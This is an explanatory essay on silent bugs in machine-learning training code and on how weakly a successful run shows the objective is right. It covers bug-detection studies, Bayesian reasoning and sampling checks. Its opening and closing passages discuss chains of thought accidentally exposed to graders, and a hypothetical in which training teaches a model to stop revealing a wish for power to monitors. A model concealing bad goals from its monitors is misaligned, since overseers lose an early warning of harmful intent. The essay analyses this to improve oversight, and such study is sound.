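Redwood also praised Anthropic for disclosing the error, and noted that the company's risk assessment did not depend much on reading chains of thought. Anthropic reached a similar verdict. It did not think the errors it had found in its training and safety processes posed significant risks at the time, but said they reflected "a standard of rigor that would be insufficient for more capable future models".

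Readers of Redwood's post disagreed about whether the exposure could have changed the reward. One argued that it could not, because in tasks like office work the reward depends on whether the model completed the task, whatever it wrote in its reasoning. If so, the implemented objective matched the intended one, and the exposure was harmless. This argument is good when the reward comes from a program that only checks whether a spreadsheet contains the right total.

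It is weaker when another model assigns the reward. That model may have instructions to consider general standards of conduct as well as the result, and even without them it may give a lower score to an answer whose reasoning includes a plan to cheat. According to Anthropic's update, the reward in some of the exposed episodes came from preference models, which score outputs by how good they seem. Anthropic acknowledges that the error would have put some training pressure on the chains of thought. The amount of pressure depends on how many such episodes there were and how often the reasoning changed the score.

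Redwood suggested a direct test: alter only the chain of thought in a sample of episodes and see whether the reward changes. If the grader is a program that checks a spreadsheet, the difference should be exactly zero. A model grader's scores vary from one attempt to the next, which could hide a small effect.

Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* describes how OpenAI discovered that some of its graders had accidentally been given models' chains of thought during reinforcement learning. OpenAI found the error by building a system to detect chains of thought that were exposed to scoring and running it on past training. It then compared the graders' scores with and without access to the chains of thought and found no easily measurable difference. A measure of how much the chains of thought reveal to a monitor also stayed roughly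 constant during the affected training.

Redwood Research said this evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern it would otherwise have had about releasing the models. It explained the remaining concern with a hypothetical case that the evidence could not rule out. The affected grader scored 1.5% of the episodes for one model, GPT-5.4 Thinking. Suppose the model's reasoning mentioned a wish for power in one in a thousand of those episodes, and the grader lowered the score only then. That would affect 15 episodes in a million, far too few to show up in a comparison of average scores. But a run of ten million episodes would contain 150 of them, which might be enough to teach the model to stop mentioning such wishes. Redwood put the probability that the training had really suppressed signs of this kind at roughly 3%.

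OpenAI also ran experiments in which it deliberately scored chains of thought, usually with more affected samples than the released models had. The properties it examined, such as how confident the reasoning sounded, did not change substantially. Redwood found this convincing for those properties but pointed out that rare admissions of bad intent might respond differently.

The accidental exposures may not be the most important influence on what models write in their reasoning. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood thinks Anthropic's models reveal less of their reasoning than OpenAI's do, but he doubts these errors are the main reason. In his view, the models do not sharply separate reasoning from answers, so training that makes the answers look good also affects the reasoning. New models also learn from text written by older ones and may pick up their habits. Both influences would remain even if the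 reward code had no bugs.

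## How often faulty training runs look normal

The cases so far show that a faulty run can look normal, but not how often this happens. Calculating the rate would require a count of all faulty runs, including those nobody noticed, and no such count exists. The nearest substitutes are a systematic search of training software at Amazon, experiments that plant bugs in working programs, and collections of bugs that people happened to find.

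### A search of new training software

In September and October 2026, Wen and colleagues used Plumbline to examine five newly released language models in three frameworks, the software packages that run training on many GPUs. They tested four of the models on all three frameworks and gpt-oss-20b on one, for 13 combinations. They found 61 problems, 32 of them silent, counting each root cause once per framework. That averages at least 4.7 problems per combination, 2.5 of them silent. A single training run would usually have fewer, because some problems appear only with particular settings or kinds of data.

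Plumbline compares each part of a run with a reference that the code under test did not produce. For example, it compares a training step's gradients with those from the model's published code, run at higher precision on an ordinary processor. Most results must match their reference exactly, but rounding prevents this for gradients, so their check allows an error of up to four times the measured noise.

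The convergence checks, which test whether a run trains stably, are closer to what developers normally look at. They first found 21 of the problems, but only one of those was silent. The comparisons with references first found 29 of the 32 silent problems, partly because some comparisons are done before the longer runs. Regardless of the order, at least 16 silent problems (26% of all 61 problems) were in runs that passed their convergence checks.

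Faulty runs could pass fairly easily, however, because they were short and the checks ignored the value of the loss. An experienced engineer would have noticed some of those that passed, such as the gpt-oss-20b run that started with a loss of 17.08.

Wen and colleagues sort the problems into seven failure patterns. The table's last column gives each pattern's usual effect on the objective, inferred from their descriptions.

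| Failure pattern | Problems | Silent | Changes the objective? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens or loss masks differ from the official release | 12 | 11 | Yes |
| Layers break when the work is split or packed differently | 14 | 6 | Usually not |
| Failures depend on the length of the text | 9 | 1 | No |
| Optimizer updates are lost or misapplied | 7 | 4 | Usually not |
| A resumed run differs from its saved state | 5 | 5 | Usually not |
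| Converting the model's file format alters the model | 10 | 5 | No |
| Jobs on several machines hang or fail to start | 4 | 0 | No |

Errors in tokens or loss masks change what the model has to predict, and all but one of the 12 were silent. Of the other 49 problems, 21 (43%) were silent. The sample of 12 is small, but the difference is what one would expect if training optimises a wrong objective as smoothly as the right one. A few of the other problems could also affect the objective. For instance, a resumed run that has lost its place in the data may repeat some examples and skip others.

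These figures describe very new software. Of the 61 problems, 28 were in a part specific to one of the new models, such as its type of attention. In 27 cases, the cause was in other teams' code that the framework relied on. A team that trains an older model with well-used code would probably have fewer problems.

### Bugs planted on purpose

Researchers who plant bugs themselves know about every one, including those with no visible effect. The method comes from mutation testing, which engineers normally use to evaluate their tests. A tool makes a small change to a working program, such as replacing a plus sign with a minus sign, and the engineers check whether any test fails. The altered program is called a mutant.

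In *How Do Injected Bugs Affect Deep Learning?*, Jia, Zhong and colleagues planted 1,832 bugs, one at a time, in a network that classifies film reviews as positive or negative and in the three libraries on which its different versions ran. Of the resulting programs, 727 crashed, 4 hung, and 1,101 (60%) finished normally. Most of those that finished did not differ significantly in accuracy from the correct program, so at least 30% of the bugs had no significant effect on accuracy.

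Bugs that changed if-statements caused more crashes, while bugs that changed assignments had more effect on accuracy. Among the bugs that let the program finish, those in data preparation had less visible effects than those in network construction or training.

Some of the harmless mutants probably left the program's behavior unchanged. For example, replacing "greater than" with "greater than or equal to" has no effect if the two values are never equal. Other mutants may have done damage too small to detect. Jia and colleagues compared ten accuracy results for each mutant with ten for the correct program. With so few results, a difference has to be nearly one standard deviation to count as significant. Each result came from about 1,066 reviews, and at an accuracy of around 80%, chance alone gives a standard deviation of 1.2 points. A bug that lowered accuracy by one point would therefore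 go undetected more than half the time.

### How DeepCrime decides that a fault is visible

Ordinary mutation testing compares single outputs, but two training runs of the same correct network can produce different results. Wen and colleagues cite a 2020 study in which identical training runs differed in accuracy by up to 2.9 points even with fixed random seeds. A tester who compares only one run of each version could therefore report a bug when the difference is due to chance, or miss a real bug because random variation hides its effect.

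Humbatova, Jahangirova and Tonella (2021), in *DeepCrime*, addressed this with repeated training. They derived 35 types of mutation from three studies of real faults and implemented 24 of them. Examples include giving some of the training data wrong labels, removing an activation function and choosing a different loss function. Their tool, DeepCrime, trains the correct program and the mutant 20 times each and compares the two sets of accuracies. It counts the fault as detected if two conditions hold:

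p < 0.05 and d ≥ 0.5

Here p is the probability of a difference at least this large if the fault had no effect, and d is Cohen's d, the difference between the two average accuracies divided by the standard deviation between runs. With 20 runs on each side, the condition on p is stricter, because it requires a d of about 0.6. If the standard deviation is half a point, a fault that lowers accuracy by less than about 0.3 points looks like chance.

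DeepCrime's main measure, the mutation score, can't be used to work out what share of its faults went undetected, because it counts only faults that are visible in a network's accuracy on its training data. The score is the share of those faults that are also visible in the network's accuracy on test data. Humbatova and colleagues give the example of deleting part of the training data. If deletions above 5% are visible on the training data but only those above 25% are visible on the test data, the score is 0.74/0.94, or 0.79. The calculation leaves out deletions below 5%, although the code still does something its developers did not intend.

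Excluding faults with no measurable effect makes sense for evaluating tests, because no test can catch them. But those are the faults that would show how often a bad run looks normal. Humbatova and colleagues also excluded faults that inevitably cause a crash, so some of the most obvious bugs are missing too.

Later studies adopted similar rules. *MuFF* (2025) uses DeepCrime's score, and *muPRL* (2024), which plants faults in reinforcement learning programs, discards both undetectable mutants and those that nearly every test exposes. *Improved Detection and Diagnosis of Faults in Deep Neural Networks* (Jahan, Shah and colleagues, 2025) labels a mutant "correct" if it is not significantly less accurate than the original. None of these datasets can show how often faults are invisible.

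### Faults that changed accuracy but not the training curve

Deep4ge, a collection of 14,227 training runs, has the same limitation, but it helps show whether faults that do affect accuracy can be detected from a run's records. To build it, Jahan (2026) planted 27 types of fault in 59 small programs from the programming forum Stack Overflow. The collection contains 9,845 faulty runs and 4,382 correct ones, with 30 measurements from each pass through the training data, including losses, gradients and weights.

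Jahan then trained simple classifiers to tell faulty runs from correct ones and tested them on programs that were not in the training data. Even with measurements from the whole run, their balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on faulty runs and on correct runs) was only 0.57 to 0.60, compared with 0.50 for guessing. More elaborate classifiers might do better, and so might an engineer who could compare a run with a correct run of the same program.

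The loss curves varied with the type of fault. With a faulty activation function, the median loss had not settled after 18 passes through the data. With a bad setting, such as a wrong learning rate, it started high but recovered within about seven passes. With faults in the layers, the optimizer or the regularization (measures against overfitting), the loss stayed close to that of a correct run throughout.

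### Whether planted bugs resemble real ones

All of these experiments rely on planted bugs behaving like real ones. *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski, 2025) tested whether they do, using 86 real faults. For each test input, it estimated how often the faulty network gave a wrong answer when the correct network gave the right one. It did the same for mutants, which are networks with planted bugs, and measured how much the two patterns overlapped.

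DeepCrime's mutants, made by introducing a fault before training, resembled the real faults more closely than mutants made by altering a trained network, which gives some support to DeepCrime's approach. However, Ahmed and colleagues selected their 86 real faults from 221, keeping only those with an observable effect, and excluded mutants that DeepCrime could not detect. Their comparison therefore cannot show whether unnoticed planted bugs resemble unnoticed real ones.

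Computing time is another obstacle. *Quality-Driven Selective Mutation for Deep Learning* (Ahmed, Makedonski and colleagues, 2026) cites a case in which DeepCrime took more than 123 hours to generate and analyse mutants of one small network for reading handwritten digits. Training a large language model 20 times for every planted bug would be too expensive, so the evidence from repeated training comes from much smaller networks.

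### Quick checks that faulty models pass

Gwardys tested models for about a second each instead of training them fully. He planted 17 types of silent bug in 103 models from popular libraries and measured how many each of several methods caught. One method was to train the model on a single batch and require the loss to fall by at least 10% within 100 steps, a looser version of the test Karpathy recommends. Another was a training monitor, which checked the same number of steps for symptoms such as exploding gradients, weights that never change or a loss that does not fall. The third was Gwardys's own tool, torchtest2, which runs 18 specific checks.

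The table shows the percentage of faulty models that each method caught, for nine of the 17 types. A detection counts only if the method did not also flag the same model without the bug.

| Planted bug | Single batch | Training monitor | torchtest2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate of zero | 89 | 77 | 96 |
| Invalid numbers in the gradients | 98 | 76 | 96 |
| A layer that the model never uses | 0 | 77 | 96 |
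| Last layer missing from the optimizer | 5 | 77 | 96 |
| Half of the input features ignored | 8 | 11 | 96 |
| Attention mask ignored | 0 | 0 | 93 |
| A layer trained that should stay frozen | 0 | 1 | 89 |
| Different examples mixed together | 0 | 1 | 65 |
| Dropout left on after training | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| All 17 types | 24 | 43 | 78 |

(Dropout randomly switches off parts of a network during training. Torchtest2 usually noticed when it stayed on, but gave only a warning, which does not count here.)

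The single-batch test mostly caught bugs that stop learning altogether. A model that ignores its attention mask or mixes up its examples can still lower its loss on one batch, so it passes. The monitor also caught bugs that leave some weights unchanged, but hardly any that change what information reaches the model.

The results were similar for 191 more models from families that Gwardys had not used while developing the tool. The single-batch test missed 78% of 2,561 faulty versions and raised no false alarms. The monitor missed 52% and also raised an alarm on 13% of the models without a planted bug.

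These averages depend on which bugs are included. A list with more variants of a zero learning rate would make the single-batch test look much better, so the rates for individual types are more informative. None of the 17 types gives the model wrong labels or rewards the wrong answers, and the single-batch test would presumably also miss most such errors.

### Collections of real bugs

Researchers who study real bugs don't have to choose which bugs to plant, but they can only count bugs that someone has found. The largest sample comes from a 2023 study of deep-learning frameworks by Chen, Liang and three others, which Wen and colleagues cite. Of the 1,000 fixed bugs it covers in four frameworks, 24.3% produced wrong results without a crash. This is a share of framework bugs, not of training runs, and some of those bugs may never have affected anyone's model.

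A much smaller sample suggests a higher share. Gwardys classified 28 PyTorch problems from Stack Overflow whose code other researchers had reproduced. Six turned out to be questions rather than bugs. Thirteen of the remaining 22 stopped with an error message, and nine (41%) were silent. With so few cases, the true share among similar posts could easily be 25% or 60%.

Other collections contain only silent errors, so they show where such errors occur but not how common they are. One was used to test TrainCheck, a tool presented at the systems conference OSDI in 2025. TrainCheck records correct training programs, infers rules that hold for all of them, and raises an alarm when a new run breaks one. According to Gwardys, it detected 18 of 20 real silent errors within one training step. Gwardys examined the 18 errors that are public and judged that testing the model alone could not catch 15 of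 them. These included data lost in transfers between GPUs, compiler bugs and a training loop that never reset its gradients.

Jiang and colleagues collected 11 known silent bugs from Megatron-LM and a related Nvidia library. Their tool, TTrace, compares one training step with the same step in a simpler program on one GPU. It estimates how much difference rounding can cause by running the simpler program again with tiny random changes to the input. TTrace detected all 11 bugs and found three new ones in the latest stable releases, and Nvidia confirmed all three. Of the 14 bugs, eight were wrong computations and six were wrong or missing communication between GPUs. A later version, nnTrace, appeared in 2026.

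Silent bugs can also survive for years in heavily used software. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries*, used language models to study old bug reports and write tests for similar mistakes in related functions. They found 31 previously unknown silent bugs in PyTorch, 74% of which had been there for more than three years. A common automatic test that compares CPU and GPU results missed 96% of them. Zhang and colleagues define silent bugs broadly, so the 31 may include slow functions and misleading messages as well as wrong calculations.

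### Bugs missing from the counts

All the counts of real bugs miss many loud bugs, because programmers fix them within minutes and never record them. This makes silent bugs look more common than they are. The counts also miss silent bugs that nobody has found, which has the opposite effect.

Suppose programmers write 100 bugs, of which 70 are loud and 30 are silent. They fix 60 of the loud ones immediately, so only the other 10 reach the public records. If people later find and record 10 of the silent bugs, half of the recorded bugs are silent. If they find only two, the share is 17%. The true share is 30% in both cases, and nobody can tell from the records alone which case applies.

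How the bugs were found may explain part of the gap between the 24.3% of framework bugs and the 52% in Amazon's search. Framework developers mostly learn of bugs when something goes wrong for a user, and crashes are hard to overlook. Wen and colleagues, by contrast, used tools built to find silent errors. Jiang and colleagues also believe that engineers catch most silent bugs during development.

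Jia and colleagues realised after their experiment that studies of real bugs have a survival bias. Many of the bugs they planted made no observable difference to the trained model, and people are unlikely to record real bugs like these. Even recorded bugs are often unusable for research. Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski cite a study in which researchers could reproduce only about 3% of the deep-learning faults reported on GitHub and Stack Overflow.

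The same bias affects the tools' success rates. TrainCheck detected 18 of 20 bugs and TTrace detected 11 of 11, but people had already noticed all of these bugs by other means. The rates for undiscovered bugs could be lower.

Plumbline's count is also incomplete. One of the five models, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, had no independent implementation for training at the versions tested, so Wen and colleagues could not use the gradient check on its layers. Errors in a reward may be even harder to count. Training data can be checked against a published model's official conversation format, but a team that writes its own reward code usually has no official version to compare it with.

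## What a successful run says about the objective

When a run succeeds, it is natural to conclude that the developers probably coded the objective correctly. Bayes' rule gives the strength of this inference. If E is an objective error and S is a run that looks successful, then

P(E|S) = P(S|E)P(E) / (P(S|E)P(E) + P(S|no E)P(no E))

Suppose a team's new code has a 30% chance of containing an error in the objective, and 95% of correct runs look successful. The chance that a successful-looking run has such an error then depends on how often faulty runs look successful.

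| Faulty runs that look successful | Chance of an error after a success | Chance of an error after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2% | 89% |
| 50% | 18% | 81% |
| 90% | 29% | 46% |

A successful run is strong evidence that the code is right when faulty runs rarely look successful. If 90% of faulty runs look successful, a success lowers the chance of an error by only about one percentage point. A failure would be more informative, but the team has only a 6.5% chance of seeing one.

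Some types of bug go unnoticed far more often than others, so no single row describes real training. Suppose the 30% consists of a 10% chance of a gross error, such as a reversed reward, and a 20% chance of an error that training tolerates, such as slightly wrong token weights. Suppose also that runs with gross errors look successful 5% of the time, and runs with tolerated errors 90%. After a run that looks successful, the chance of a gross error falls from 10% to 0.6%, but the chance of a tolerated one rises slightly, from 20% to 21%.

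Repeating the run may not help much, because the same code repeats the same error every time. In the middle row of the table, half of the faulty runs look successful. If half of the possible errors always show and the other half never do, three successes in a row leave the chance of an error at 20%. That is slightly higher than after one success, because in this example correct runs occasionally fail but runs with a hidden error never do. If instead each faulty run had an independent 50% chance of looking successful, three successes would lower the chance of an error to 6%.

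Some successes should make a team more suspicious. Suppose a new method has a 3% chance of containing a leak before it is tested. If half of all leaks lower the loss by 5%, but only 2% of correct new methods do, then seeing that improvement raises the chance of a leak from 3% to 44%.

### Severe tests

Mayo (2018), in *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing*, makes a similar point without assigning probabilities to claims. She argues that data support a claim only if they agree with it and the claim would very probably have done worse on the test if it were false. Mayo calls a test that meets the second condition severe. She uses the phrase "bad evidence, no test" for cases where the method would almost certainly have produced agreement even if the claim were false.

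In one of Mayo's examples, from cancer research at Duke University, more than 100 patients signed up between 2007 and 2010 for trials that used a statistical model to choose their chemotherapy. A student later revealed that the developers had removed over half of the original samples and kept the ones that fitted the model best in validation. This almost guaranteed good validation results. When researchers at another cancer centre kept the training and test data separate, the model's predictions were no better than chance.

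A training run can test one claim much more severely than another. If the loss falls steadily to a low value, the optimizer is probably working, because most broken optimizers would not produce that result. But the falling loss is weak evidence that the labels are right, because it falls just as smoothly with many kinds of wrong label.

A claim can also be probable even if it has been poorly tested. If an experienced team gets the objective wrong in only 1% of its projects, that record gives it good reason to be 99% confident in the objective of its next project, and an uninformative run doesn't change that probability.

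Debugging can make a successful run weaker evidence that the objective is correct. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the code has a certain objective error, and that a run looks successful 20% of the time with the error and almost always without it. If the first run looks successful, the chance of an error falls to 8%. But if the team keeps changing random seeds and settings until a run looks right, code with the error has an 89% chance of at least one apparent success within ten attempts, even if nobody touches the faulty line. Someone who hears only that a run eventually worked within those ten attempts should still put the chance of an error at 28%.

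Mayo (2025), in *Severe Testing*, criticises a common Bayesian method for missing this kind of selection. The method uses the Bayes factor, the probability of the observed data under one hypothesis divided by their probability under another. It does not account for how the researchers searched for the data or the hypothesis. The calculation above avoids this problem only because it treats the whole search as the observation. Nobody could do that calculation if the team reported only the final run.

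Mayo's other objection is that a hypothesis can easily beat a very bad rival. A single white swan refutes the hypothesis that all swans are black and fits the hypothesis that 90% are white, but it does little to show that the share is 90% and not 30%. Similarly, if the real reward works much better than a coin-flip reward used as a control, it contains some information about the right answers, but it could still score one type of wrong answer as correct every time.

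Checking that a test can detect a known error helps make the test severe. Mayo illustrates this with bathroom scales. She weighs herself on three scales before and after a trip, and all three show a gain of at least four pounds. All three also register an extra three pounds when she picks up three one-pound books. It would be a strange coincidence if scales that weigh the books correctly were all wrong about her weight gain.

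Wen and colleagues use known errors in the same way. For some of Plumbline's checks, the system adds a fault to a copy of the input, and the check passes only if it detects that fault. They also tested the limit for their gradient comparison, which is four times the measured noise. The difference was at most 3.44 times the noise in runs without a known defect, and at least 4.35 times in steps that failed because of a known defect. The limit separates the two groups narrowly, so a slightly weaker defect could pass.

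A team could also plant an error in a whole training run, for example by giving 5% of the examples a wrong label or making the reward code accept one type of wrong answer, and train a small model. If that run looks as good as the original, the original's success is no evidence against an error of that type. The experiment gives a rough value for P(S|E), which the team would otherwise have to guess.

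*Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) applies Mayo's idea to finished models. An algorithm has discriminant validity if it predicts what its developers meant it to predict and not something related. The paper treats discriminant validity as a hypothesis and constructs a test that a model without it would probably fail.

### The same loss with different predictions

A good loss is a weak test partly because very different models can have the same loss. In *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with 76.8 million parameters for 5,000 steps and copied it at various points during training. They added a perturbation of size 0.00001 to the weights of one copy, then continued training both copies on the same data in the same order.

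From step 2,000, the most sensitive point sampled, the two copies diverged widely within 200 steps, although their validation losses were nearly equal. Their most likely next tokens differed at 35.7% of positions, and their answers differed on 16.2% of benchmark questions. When both copies continued the same prompts, only 0.8% of the texts were identical.

The benchmark scores didn't reveal the change either. On 200 questions from PIQA, a two-choice test of physical common sense, 28 answers changed but accuracy stayed at exactly 56%, so 14 must have gone from right to wrong and 14 from wrong to right.

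Liu and colleagues attribute the stable loss to near-ties between the model's top word choices. Suppose a model gives *stove* a probability of 0.26 and *table* 0.25, and a small change in the weights swaps them. The model's first choice changes, but the average loss hardly moves, because the loss rises by only 0.04 when the right word is *stove* and falls by 0.04 when it is *table*. The difference grows in generated text because each new word depends on all the earlier ones.

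The effect was much weaker in other tests. At step 4,000, the same perturbation changed none of the 200 PIQA answers. In a model with about 1.5 billion parameters, perturbations changed 2.3% of the top predictions. The separation between the copies also closely followed the learning rate, which usually falls toward the end of training, so a nearly finished model may be less sensitive to perturbations.

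Neither copy had an objective error, and neither was clearly better. An objective error would push predictions in a consistent direction instead of settling near-ties at random. But if a third of a model's predictions can change without visibly affecting the loss, a consistent change in a much smaller share could easily go unnoticed. Small objective errors are especially hard to detect from the loss because the intended loss rises only in proportion to the square of the error's size.

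The study also reveals a problem with comparing finished models. A team that suspects a bug might train a second model with trusted code and look for differences in the predictions. The team might find many differences even if both programs are correct.

### What makes an observation informative

Bayes' rule has a shorter form in terms of odds:

odds of an error afterwards = odds before × P(observation|error) / P(observation|no error)

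An observation helps distinguish two objectives only if it is more likely under one than the other, meaning that the likelihood ratio differs from 1. A falling loss is about as likely under most incorrect objectives as under the correct one, so its ratio is close to 1. The most useful observations are those for which someone can work out in advance what correct code would produce.

The starting loss can help a team find some implementation errors before training begins. For an untrained model with 50,000 possible tokens, it should be near ln 50,000, or 10.8. If a loss mask excludes half of the tokens but the code still divides by the full number, the loss starts near 5.4 instead. But labels shifted by one position leave the starting loss at 10.8, so this check can't detect that error.

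*A Recipe for Training Neural Networks* also recommends comparing the model with a second one trained with every input set to zero. The second model can learn only how common each label is, so it should do worse than the real one. If a bug has shuffled the labels so that they no longer match their inputs, the real inputs don't help either, and the two models do about equally well on validation data. The real model's loss curve alone might not reveal the bug, because the loss still falls as the model learns the label frequencies.

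The final loss is informative if the team has an independent estimate of the loss floor. The team can get an exact floor by running the training code on artificial data. In the earlier two-symbol language, for example, misaligned labels would give a different final loss from correct ones. Real text has no known floor, but the same data code can process both artificial data and real text.

For classification, human labels can give an estimate of the loss floor. *A Recipe for Training Neural Networks* suggests labelling the test data twice and scoring one set of labels against the other. Suppose there are two classes and the two sets agree on 90.5% of the examples. If every example is equally ambiguous, each label matches the more common choice 95% of the time, and the floor is about 0.20. If 81% of the examples are completely clear and the rest are equally likely to get either label, the agreement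 is the same but the floor is about 0.13. Other patterns of ambiguity give floors between these two, as long as both sets of labels come from equally reliable people.

A test loss of 0.03 would then be strong evidence of a leak, since no correct model should be able to predict other people's coin flips. A loss of 0.40 would be much weaker evidence of an error, since a weak model could also produce it.

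Rewards seldom have a known correct average, but developers often know what should affect them. *DynaCF* (2026) uses this knowledge to test reward models on pairs of answers. It rewrites the better answer with the same content but different formatting, length or tone, and measures how much its lead in score changes. Suppose the better answer scores 2.0 and the other scores 1.5. If removing the bullet points from the better answer lowers its score to 1.2, its lead falls from 0.5 to −0.3 and the reward model ranks the worse answer higher, which would be very unlikely if the reward were correct.

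That test alone is not enough, because a bug that gave every answer the same reward would pass it. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) therefore also replaces the correct final answer to a mathematics problem with a wrong one, which should lower the reward, and a wrong answer with the correct one, which should raise it. The paper reports the average change in reward and how often the reward moves in the right direction.

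Such a test can detect smaller effects when repeated runs vary less. For example, Wen and colleagues found that training code for GLM-5.3-Flash did not restore the optimizer's step count when it resumed an interrupted run. The resumed run's loss differed from that of an uninterrupted run by up to 3.7%. Repeated uninterrupted runs differed by at most 0.02%, so chance was a very poor explanation for the larger difference.

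OpenAI's comparison of graders with and without access to chains of thought was less sensitive. Redwood Research points out that two graders without access might disagree 3% of the time just because their instructions are worded differently. The comparison could then fail to detect that access changed 1% of the scores. Redwood suggests reporting the average change in reward as a fraction of the reward's normal variation, which would give a clearer upper limit on the effect.

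### Reading a sample of reward inputs

The most direct check is to read what the reward code receives. Anthropic's error gave this code access to the chain of thought in about 8% of episodes. If q is the share of episodes with a fault, the chance that a random sample of n episodes contains at least one of them is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If a fault shows up in 8% of episodes (q = 8%) and you spend an afternoon reading 100 of them, you have a 99.98% chance of seeing at least one example. In the earlier calculation, finding none would lower the chance of such a fault from 30% to about 0.01%, whereas a successful training run might hardly change it.

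The earlier error in Claude Opus 4.6 affected less than 0.01% of episodes. At a rate of 0.01%, a random sample of 100 has a 1% chance of including an affected episode. A 95% chance would require reading about 30,000 episodes, compared with 36 for the larger error. Random sampling is inefficient for faults this rare. The affected episodes were concentrated near the end of training, and if all of them had been in the last 1% of the run, a sample of 100 episodes from that part would have had a 63% chance of including one.

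These figures assume the reader recognises the fault. In a sample of 100 episodes with the larger error, about eight would contain a chain of thought. A reader who doesn't know that the reward code should never receive one could read all eight and find nothing wrong. A reader who knows the rule but overlooks nine cases in ten has a 55% chance of noticing at least one.

A program can check every episode, but only for faults that someone has thought of. It therefore helps to have a person read a small sample as well, since they might notice a fault that nobody expected.

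### If the model performs well anyway

If a finished model performs well, a bug in its training code doesn't matter for the properties that the developers have measured. Suppose a team tests how often a network misreads house numbers, using photographs like those it will process later. The result is just as valid whether or not the training code had bugs, though correct code might have produced a better network, as it did with word2vec.

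The objection fails for properties that nobody measured. An accuracy test, for example, would miss the longer wrong answers that dividing by answer length can cause.

Even when the team tests for a failure, the failure may be too rare for the test to catch. A model that misbehaves in 0.3% of conversations has about a 5% chance of behaving well in all 1,000 randomly chosen test conversations, yet it would misbehave about 30,000 times in ten million conversations. Rare failures can also occur with a correct objective, but a faulty one may reward them.

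OpenAI's accidental exposure of chains of thought shows how specific the unmeasured property can be. In Redwood's hypothetical case, the model learns not to mention a wish for power. Redwood thinks the chain of thought would probably still reveal a plan to do something harmful, so monitoring for harmful actions would work about as well as before. But the developers would lose an early sign that the model had bad goals, and a test of the monitoring could give a good result without detecting that loss.

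The strength of a good result as evidence also depends on what the developers chose to report. Redwood found OpenAI's evidence very reasonable assuming the details the company left out would support its conclusion, but "absolutely not convincing" assuming the company reports selectively. An outsider who sees only successful tests has the same problem as someone who hears about only the last of ten training runs.

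Finding the bug is useful even when every test so far has gone well, because the developers then know what to measure next. For example, if the code divided by answer length, they can compare the lengths of right and wrong answers. If a mask left out the final token, they can count how many replies fail to stop.
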